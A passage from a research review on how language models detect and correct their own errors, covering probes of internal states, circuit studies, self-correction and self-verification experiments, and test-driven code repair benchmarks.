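Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the missing connection by copying Qwen's internal state from layer 22, at the first digit of the equation's result, and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Success on the solutions with two matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on those where only the equation was wrong. The other models improved similarly. This is better evidence than the position of the components alone, because supplying the missing result largely removed the failure.

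In the experiment, the models had to judge sums of two single-digit numbers without any written working. The result shows how a model can have the right answer and still not use it when checking. Tests that a model writes for its own code can have the same weakness, but it is unknown whether models check code with similar components. The experiment doesn't show that current models can't check arithmetic, because a leading model of 2026 would be very unlikely to accept 5 + 8 = 16.

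### Signals of error inside the model

A model's internal state can also contain the correct answer while the model writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and trained probes on its internal state just before it answered. The probes could usually read the first digit of the correct sum, even when the model then wrote a different one. The probes probably weren't computing the sums themselves, because the two numbers were readable in an early layer but the correct result only in later ones.

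The researchers predicted the model's errors with over 90% accuracy by combining this information with the answer the model was about to give. They also used the probes on word problems, asking the model to redo only the steps that looked wrong. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

Probes can also predict whether a model's code will work. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used Qwen3-4B's internal state before it had written anything to predict whether it would solve each of 444 programming problems. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length. The probe may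 have detected how difficult each problem was for the model. It can't have detected a fault in the code, because the model hadn't written any yet.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a model answers a question. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It was then shown each answer again, marked it correct or incorrect, and gave a second answer. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal state at the line break right after the answer, which comes before the instruction to check it.

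The table compares these probes with the best prediction from visible signals, such as the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In the first two rows, the visible signals also included whether the answer was right.

| What is predicted | Visible signals (AUROC) | Internal state (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
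| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is then right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The very high figures are for predicting Gemma's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is correct. Predicting a successful correction was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.614 for Gemma. That is better than the visible signals, which had no predictive value, but too low to select individual answers reliably. The AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was higher, at 0.774.

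Gemma uses the signal at the line break. When the researchers scrambled the answer in the checking prompt, Gemma could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. Restoring some later positions recovered none of it, although probes could detect the same information there. Removing the signal at the line break alone did not reduce the ability, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

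Even so, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers. This difference is related to the blind spot that models showed for their own errors in experiments on self-correction. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. In terms of the earlier formula, it corrected roughly 15% of its wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong ones.

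Other models use such information less. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models respond to an answer suggested by a tool or a person. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In Llama, the researchers could read the model's verdict on the suggestion from its internal state, but strengthening or weakening that verdict had almost no effect on the answer. In Gemma, doing so did affect the answer, which agrees with the results of Kumaran and colleagues.

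Attempts to use error signals to improve answers have mostly failed. The usual method is steering, in which researchers push the model's internal state away from the pattern that a probe associates with errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested steering on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it corrected no wrong answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a gain of at most 4%, although in 65% of the wrong solutions the model stated high confidence while its internal state showed a sign of error. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no dependable gain from steering in six code models of a different type, which refine a whole text in stages.

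This is probably because a sign of error doesn't contain the correct answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues succeeded by giving the check the result it lacked. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise reads two quantities from a model, the sum of the digits in a column and the amount carried into it, and uses them to catch and correct wrong digits. This works for addition because researchers know which quantities to look for, but nobody has a comparable list for an ordinary program.

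### Whether circuits explain errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces a model's overall performance. If the model is nearly always right, a circuit can score well on this measure without explaining any of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the models they come from (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026).

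One of their tasks uses sentences such as one in which Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to somebody, which the model has to complete with "Sara". GPT-2 small, an old and closely studied model, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 such sentences. In the main test, four circuits for this task matched the model's output on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that didn't reproduce an error gave the right answer, so the circuits had left out whatever caused the errors.

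Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of one of these circuits. Adding 63 of them, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Some of the added heads carried information about the object. When the team replaced it with information for the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name again in 107 of the 137 errors that it had reproduced only after the additions. The object should not affect who receives it, so these errors resemble those in the word problems where models subtracted the smaller kiwis.

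The gap didn't appear in every case. One circuit for completing Python function documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. On some science questions, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that the model had favoured by an equally narrow margin.

Given these results, the partial rules for arithmetic explain correct sums better than incorrect ones. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuits using only sums that the models got right, and found only a slight difference when they compared these with wrong sums. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built their circuits from solutions that the models had correctly judged, so those circuits may be missing parts that contribute to other errors. But when they intervened on solutions that the models had misjudged, both interventions made the models detect the errors.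 Their explanation of those failures therefore doesn't depend on having found the whole circuit.

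## Experiments on self-correction without outside feedback

A model's internal state can show signs of an error that the model doesn't act on. Several papers in 2023 reported that asking a model to check its answer made the answer better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments and found that the gains disappeared when nobody told the models which answers were right.

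### Telling a model when to stop

In these experiments, a model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again with its criticism added to the prompt. It could repeat the review and the new answer once. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

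In the earlier papers, researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and had the model revise only the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then ran it without the correct answers, so the model had to decide whether to keep each answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After revision, only wrong answers sent back | After revision, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
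| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Sending back only wrong answers reduces the corruption rate to zero, so accuracy can't fall. It also reveals that the model's choice was wrong, so on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, the model can eliminate that option. If GPT-3.5 had picked another option at random each time, without repeating itself, it would have found the right one in half of the cases it first got wrong. Its accuracy would then have been 87.9%, so nearly all of its gain on this test could have come from elimination.

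Without that help, every score in the table fell. GPT-4 got 13 fewer of the 200 word problems right. So many of its first answers were correct that, by the two-rate formula, revision would have raised its score only if the correction rate were more than 21 times the corruption rate. GPT-3.5's score fell much further on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there tend to look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them.

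The wording of the request also affected the results. With one of three prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the word problems fell by only half a percentage point, or one question in 200. But none of the three prompts improved accuracy for either GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier papers had made unequal comparisons. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With an early version of GPT-3.5, a debate using nine answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task from another paper, the requirements were clearer in the request for revision than in the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

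People still quote the paper's title, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) all predate reasoning models. The results are still good evidence about how to test self-correction, but they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Puzzles that a program can check

GPT-4 made few mistakes on the school problems, so revision had little to fix. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave the same model tasks it usually failed. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans a sequence of moves to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words disguised.

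GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate query. It then tried again with its criticism and all its earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison set-up, a program that is always right judged the solutions instead. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each set-up.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges its own work | Program says only "right" or "wrong" | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
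|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct solutions it had to judge. It classified 72.4% of all solutions correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every solution. Under Yu and colleagues' condition, checking helps only if the share of correct solutions rejected plus the share of wrong solutions accepted is less than 1. The sum was about 1.02 for graph colouring and 0.98, barely better than chance, for Mystery Blocksworld. It was 0.34 for ordinary Blocksworld, where self-correction did help.

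The Game of 24 fits less well. GPT-4's judgements were about as good as in Blocksworld, yet its score fell from 5% to 3%. That drop of two puzzles in a hundred may be chance. The condition also assumes fresh attempts, whereas GPT-4 saw all its failed attempts each time. Those earlier attempts seem to have helped little, because asking the same question again worked about as well as asking with the history and a verdict (last column of the table).

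GPT-4 evidently had trouble checking answers even when the check was computationally easy. A program can check a graph colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of every connection, but GPT-4's written criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it computed a result of 24 for 81.6% of a set of correct expressions but accepted only 79.1% of them, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still marked the expression wrong.

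### The same error in two places

These failures could mean that the models lacked the knowledge to recognise their mistakes, or that they had it and didn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two explanations by planting the same error in different parts of a conversation. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. When the 3 was placed at the start of the model's own reply for it to continue, the model left the error uncorrected and stopped, but when the 3 was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2.

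If $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of questions that the model ends up getting right when the error is in its own reply, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share when it is in the user's message, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The errors ranged from slips on trivial questions to real mistakes that language models had made in long mathematical solutions. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

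A model that corrects an error in a user's message must know enough to correct the same error in its own reply. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the models' blind spot for their own errors shrank by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate where the error is or what the right answer would be, so the results suggest that the models have an ability to correct themselves that ordinary prompts often don't trigger.

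A plausible reason lies in the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in the example replies that developers use to train models after pretraining. In five common collections for ordinary models, at least three quarters of the examples contained none of these words. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write example replies normally submit the polished version, so their examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

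To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model, and Llama's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but most of the test questions were, so Llama probably developed a habit of correcting itself rather than getting better at arithmetic.

Tsui also measured the average difference between the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in the two versions of the conversation. Subtracting this difference made the models correct more errors in their own replies. But adding "Wait" barely changed the internal states in that direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

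Tsui rightly warns against reading 64.5% as the share of mistakes that models overlook in practice. The model would hardly ever make the planted mistake "1 + 1 = 3" itself. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the misses may also reflect a lack of prompting, but for most natural errors a lack of knowledge is just as possible.

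Every question in the benchmark also contains an error, so the scores measure how often "Wait" leads a model to correct a wrong answer, but not how often it would lead a model to spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues' results show that how often models spoil right answers can determine whether revision is worthwhile. The two versions of the conversation also prompt the model differently. A model is likely to react when a user writes "The answer is 3", but when it continues its own reply, no one has asked it to check anything.

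### Reviewing work in a fresh session

If models handle errors better when the text seems to come from somebody else, a simple remedy would be to copy the finished work into a new conversation and ask for a review there. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than those in the experiments so far. The model produced ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were inserted into each.

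The model then reviewed them in four ways, three times each. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the model finds in a review with the share of its reported errors that match a planted one.

| Type of review | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
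| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a significant advantage over the single review too, but it tested only the first of the three runs, and in the second run the single review did better. Song also excluded the third run of the single review because most of its results appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the average advantage over all three runs would have been significant.

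Given the blind spot, one would expect a larger difference. A likely reason it is small is that a review request, even in the same session, already prompts the model to look for errors. In Tsui's experiment, "Wait" was needed to do this. The remaining comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since the reviews in the two conditions were in different languages.

Opus 4.6 found less than 30% of the planted errors in each kind of review. The automatic matching probably makes the model look worse than it was, because it counted complaints about real problems that nobody had planted as false alarms.

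Removing the conversation also hides the user's requirements from the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only `sorted(xs)[-2]` in a function called `second_largest` can't know that the user asked for distinct numbers. Giving the model the original request should help it catch such faults, but in this experiment it didn't raise the score.

### What reasoning models do when they check

Reasoning models produce "Wait" without being asked. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered from errors in their own text slightly more often than from errors in a user's. However, studies of the reasoning these models write out suggest that their frequent rechecking may contribute less to their accuracy than this result implies.

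In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every place in the working where an answer appeared, and people judged 94% of a sample of these identifications correct. This let the researchers compare the first answer with everything that came after it.

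Over 90% of the passages that the models wrote after their first answer left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of these passages corrected a wrong answer. The models generated 17% to 48% of their tokens after the first answer, but this raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

If most first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm most of them, so the 90% alone doesn't show that the checks were useless. The accuracy gain is more informative. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that it corrected a net one in ten of its wrong answers. That is a poor rate for so much work, but still an improvement, whereas GPT-4's revisions on the same kind of problem made its answers worse.

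Kang and colleagues counted only what happens after a model gives a complete answer. A model may also catch a mistake partway through a solution. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four reasoning models. The models commented on their own reasoning in about a third or more of all steps. For Qwen3 8B, 40% to 58% of these comments rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result.

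The remaining 5% to 15% of rechecks lead to corrections, so a solution with 20 rechecks would contain one to three. Missing even one can make the final answer wrong. Long and colleagues therefore didn't remove every recheck. They built a collection of past rechecks and told the model to move on only when similar ones had nearly always confirmed the result. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

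Both studies found the most checking on MATH500, the easiest of their problem sets or close to it, and less on the much harder AIME problems, where models had more reason to check. A user therefore can't tell from the amount of visible checking or the length of a solution whether the model has detected a difficulty.

Rechecking may still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped after either one or six appearances of the answer, with the same total amount of text. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer solutions. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers hypothesize that repeated checks expose a model to several routes to the same answer, which helps it choose a good route the first time.

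### Asking for a better kind of reflection

The quality of the checks may matter more than their number. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical working, nearly all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, into 17 types. Simple checking for errors was common, but asking why an attempt had failed and changing the approach as a result was rare.

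DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong initial answers, and all five corrections concerned the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In most cases the models repeated their initial reasoning, so any misunderstanding in it remained.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the working after the wrong answer and asked the model to reflect more fully, giving it instructions and examples of how to look for the cause of a failure, consider alternatives and change strategy. This time the models reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

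This is encouraging, but all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would make wrong. Asking the model to find the cause of a failure also more or less reveals that there was one. The model might have got some of the 43 right on any new attempt. The researchers did find more effective self-checking in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, without this help.

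### A task with rules but no single answer

A mathematics problem has one right answer, which a model can try to check by solving the problem another way. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a more open task. The models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing test question.

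The models' first attempts were valid in 59 of 256 cases, or 23%. The models were then told which questions had failed, wrote an explanation or advice for themselves, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose to 44%.

The models kept their valid questions and replaced only those known to have failed, so this wasn't self-correction in the strict sense. The gain also doesn't show that reflection worked, because retrying alone would have raised the share of valid questions. If each replacement had the same 23% chance of being valid as a first attempt, the final share would have been $0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.23$, or about 41%. In the version of the task where models had to invent questions, 28% ended up valid, slightly below the 31% expected from retrying alone. In the version where they could adapt existing trick questions, 60% ended up valid, compared with an expected 49%, so something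 beyond luck probably helped there.

When a new attempt failed, it broke the same rule as before 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues emphasize this figure, but a few kinds of fault were so common that 75% would have matched by chance. The excess of about 11 points is real, and one case shows how it can arise. A model falsely wrote that a well-known puzzle about lily pads wasn't part of the test, and submitted it. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the puzzle again. The model could state the rule, but it didn't compare its question with the ones the rule excluded.

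The reasoning models had no advantage. In one of the paper's analyses, they gained 3.6 points while the others gained 11.1, but that conflicts with its results for individual models, in which both groups gained about 22 points. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because language models decided which questions were valid and agreed only moderately with human judges.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

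If models seldom correct themselves because their training didn't teach them to, developers could teach them. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A later experiment separates learning to solve problems from learning to judge solutions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each version for correct answers and a second only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. A third copy alternated between the two kinds of training. The judging examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

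The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, then accuracy in judging another model's solutions. Random verdicts would score about 50% on a set split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solving problems** | | | |
| Trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
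| Trained on both in turn | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| **Judging solutions** | | | |
| Before this training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems didn't make them better at judging answers, which matches what Yu and colleagues saw in their tiny models. More surprisingly, models rewarded only for their verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and did so with shorter working. The 7B model needed about a quarter as many tokens.

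To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave the 7B model partial solutions with mistakes inserted and had it continue. The copy trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than the copy trained to solve. Better judgement also made it easier to choose among several answers. After the 1.5B model was trained to judge, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on three of four problem sets by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The largest gain was on a set of 30 problems and amounts to one more solved. Before the training, adding the verdicts had lowered accuracy on one set by 3.6 points.

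Models trained to judge answers were better at judging than models trained to solve problems, but this advantage shrank quickly with model size, from 16 points for the smallest model to 10 for the middle one and less than 1 for the largest. It is therefore unclear whether a leading model would gain anything. The experiment also covers only mathematics, where a program can produce the training labels by comparing each answer with the correct one. The trained model judges answers without outside feedback, but it learned to do so from a great deal of outside feedback in the form of these labels.

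### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A model can't work out a birthday step by step, but it might recognise the right date even when it can't produce it, much as people recognise a name they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this kind of generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts* by teaching models facts they couldn't have seen before.

The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on differently worded statements of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply each fact, confirm a correct statement of it, and reject a false one. Every model learned to judge the statements before it could supply the facts. For a period in between, the models judged statements well above chance but could supply almost none of the facts.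 When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, the ability to supply the facts collapsed, while the ability to judge statements of them declined more slowly.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern with real data. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about past share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When an event had little coverage, the models could neither give the correct answer nor judge whether an answer was correct. With somewhat more coverage they could judge answers but not give them, and with a lot they could do both. Self-correction is thus most likely to work on facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times, and least likely to work on very rare facts, where Kalai and colleagues predict the most errors.

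The gap may be smaller for a model's own mistakes. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a model's own wrong answers are plausible to the model. This may be why Gemma 3 27B accepted most of its wrong trivia answers.

Self-checking can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with new ones, the models began to give the new answers but still confirmed the old ones as well. Nothing in the data indicated that the old answers were now false, and real updates seldom do so either. The experiment didn't include code, but if a software library renamed a function, a model could similarly write the old name it had learned and then approve it when checking.

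### Which conditions favour self-correction

In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the well-known failures are specific to particular models, prompts and tasks rather than evidence of a general inability. The experiments support this conclusion, but they differ in so many ways that comparing their scores directly would be misleading.

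The type of model makes the clearest difference, and some of Tsui's results show that size doesn't explain it. Qwen3 32B can run with or without written reasoning. When an error was planted in its own reply, it reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without reasoning raised its rate to 79.3%. The parameters were the same each time, so the difference came from whether the model went back over its text. How a model learned to do this also matters. The small Qwen2.5 models became better judges mainly when the training rewarded judging.

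Whether a model is checking its own text or someone else's matters less than its blind spot for its own errors suggests. The difference is large when an error is planted and the model isn't asked to look for it. When the model is asked for a review, as Claude Opus 4.6 was, moving the text to a new session helps only slightly, if at all.

Successful self-correction also depends heavily on whether the model can check its answer in a way that could give a different result. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 could follow a plan move by move and see where it ended, and its self-correction helped. For the trick questions, the models had to remember every existing question, and their checks repeated the mistake. A model that has written `sorted(xs)[-2]` can trace the code on a list with duplicates, much as GPT-4 could follow a Blocksworld plan, but this won't help if it has misread the request.

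## Experiments on debugging with tests and error messages

Running a program can give the model that wrote it new information about the code, which rereading the code does not. How much this helps depends on which part of debugging is difficult for the model.

### The steps of debugging

To debug the earlier faulty line, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, a programmer has to notice that the function may be wrong and find an input that shows it, such as [5, 5, 3]. The programmer then has to locate the cause, which is that the sorted list keeps duplicates, before repairing the line by adding `set`. Somebody who has tried only [1, 2, 3] has no reason to start debugging, because the line returns the right answer for that input.

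When a bug report includes an input that makes the code fail, such as [5, 5, 3], the model doesn't have to find one itself, and an error message with a line number helps it locate the cause. Most experiments on repair begin with a test that has already failed, so they show how well models locate and repair known faults, but not whether the models would have found those faults themselves.

### Finding an input that exposes the fault

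Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately in *VIBEPASS*. They collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 contest problems. Each passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They left out programs that crashed, because those faults are easy to detect. They paired each faulty program with a human-written reference program that passed every test.

Twelve models then tried to write a test that would trigger a fault in each program, and the researchers checked the tests' expected outputs against the reference. The experiment measured reasoning alone, so the models couldn't run the code to try out their tests.

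When the researchers told the models that a program was faulty, 86.4% of the models' inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of their tests triggered the fault. The models mostly had trouble choosing the input. On 63.8% of the programs, they found an input on which the faulty program and the reference disagreed, and they nearly always predicted the right output for it. A model can write a valid input just by following the format in the problem statement, but to expose a fault it also needs an idea of how the particular program goes wrong.

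In a harder version, the models had to decide whether each program was faulty and write a test if they thought it was. They judged 71.4% of the programs correctly, and in 49.9% of cases they recognised the fault and wrote a test that triggered it. The table shows six of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Solves the problems itself | Valid input, told of fault | Triggers fault, told of fault | Recognises fault unaided | Recognises and triggers fault |
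|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 88.4% | 68.2% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 89.0% | 68.8% | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 92.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 89.6% | 26.0% | 39.9% | 15.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.1% | 86.4% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 49.9% |

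A model's skill at writing programs was a poor predictor of its skill at exposing faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but exposed far fewer faults without help.

The 71.4% appears to be the share of faulty programs that the models recognised, because each model's score corresponds to a whole number of the 173 faulty programs. A model that called every program faulty would then score 100%. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the models would call correct code faulty, which matters a great deal when most of the code is correct.

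Telling models that a program was faulty didn't make up for their failure to notice the fault. Once told, they wrote a test that triggered the fault 71.2% of the time for programs they had recognised as faulty unaided, but 33.6% of the time for programs they had misjudged. Some faults are presumably harder to see, and a model told that one exists must still work out what it is.

### How a test can make repair worse

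Bansal and colleagues also asked eleven of the models to repair faulty programs, and always told them that a fault existed. In the first version, the models received no test. In the second, they received a test from the earlier experiment, which might or might not trigger the fault. In the third, they wrote their own test before attempting the repair.

The models repaired the most programs when given no test. Their average success rate was 58.6% with no test, 55.9% with a supplied test and 51.8% with one they wrote themselves. Only a little over half of the tests of either kind triggered the fault, which means many were misleading.

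A poor test can mislead a model in two ways. Suppose a model is told that `second_largest` is faulty and is given the input [1, 2, 3] with the expected output 2 as evidence. The function handles this input correctly, so the model may change code that works while looking for the fault. A test that wrongly expects 5 for [5, 5, 3] is worse, because it gives the model a reason to keep the fault. If the model could run the code, it would see that the function passes both tests and that neither is evidence of a fault.

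To separate the effect of bad tests from the effect of testing in general, the researchers looked at programs for which both the supplied test and the model's own test were valid and triggered the fault. Each model had between 32 and 115 such programs. The models repaired 64.2% of them with their own tests and 57.8% with the supplied ones, and most models did better with their own.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a test helps more when it fits the model's own reasoning. But the models repaired 63.9% of the same programs without a test, so a good test of their own made almost no difference. A model that can write such a test may already understand the fault, in which case the test adds nothing. When someone else supplies the test, the model still has to work out why the program fails it.

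Averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with and without their own tests. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model at unaided repair, but its success rate fell from 86.1% to 66.8% when it had to write a test first.

Having most of a working program seems to have helped the models surprisingly little. The eleven models solved the same problems from scratch 60.4% of the time, slightly more often than they repaired the faulty programs. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, likewise found that models solved more contest problems from scratch than by patching faulty submissions, even when a person had needed only a small change to fix them. The models they tested also tended to change more lines than necessary, and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution.

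### Repair without any tests

Repeated repair can damage code when a model has no signal to stop. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models look for bugs in 800 contest programs, fix what they found and then check the result again. The models had no test results and no record of their earlier changes.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one fix at a time, each revision broke 29.3% of the programs that were correct at that point and repaired 6.2% of those that were wrong. If those rates stayed constant, about 17% of the programs would end up correct, according to the earlier formula for repeated revision. Rewriting the whole file each time did less harm, and when the starting programs were faulty, the repair rate was slightly higher than the breakage rate (10.1% against 7.3%). In some runs, the model kept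 adding and removing the same change, sometimes switching between a correct version and a faulty one. A single test that triggered the fault would have shown which version to keep.

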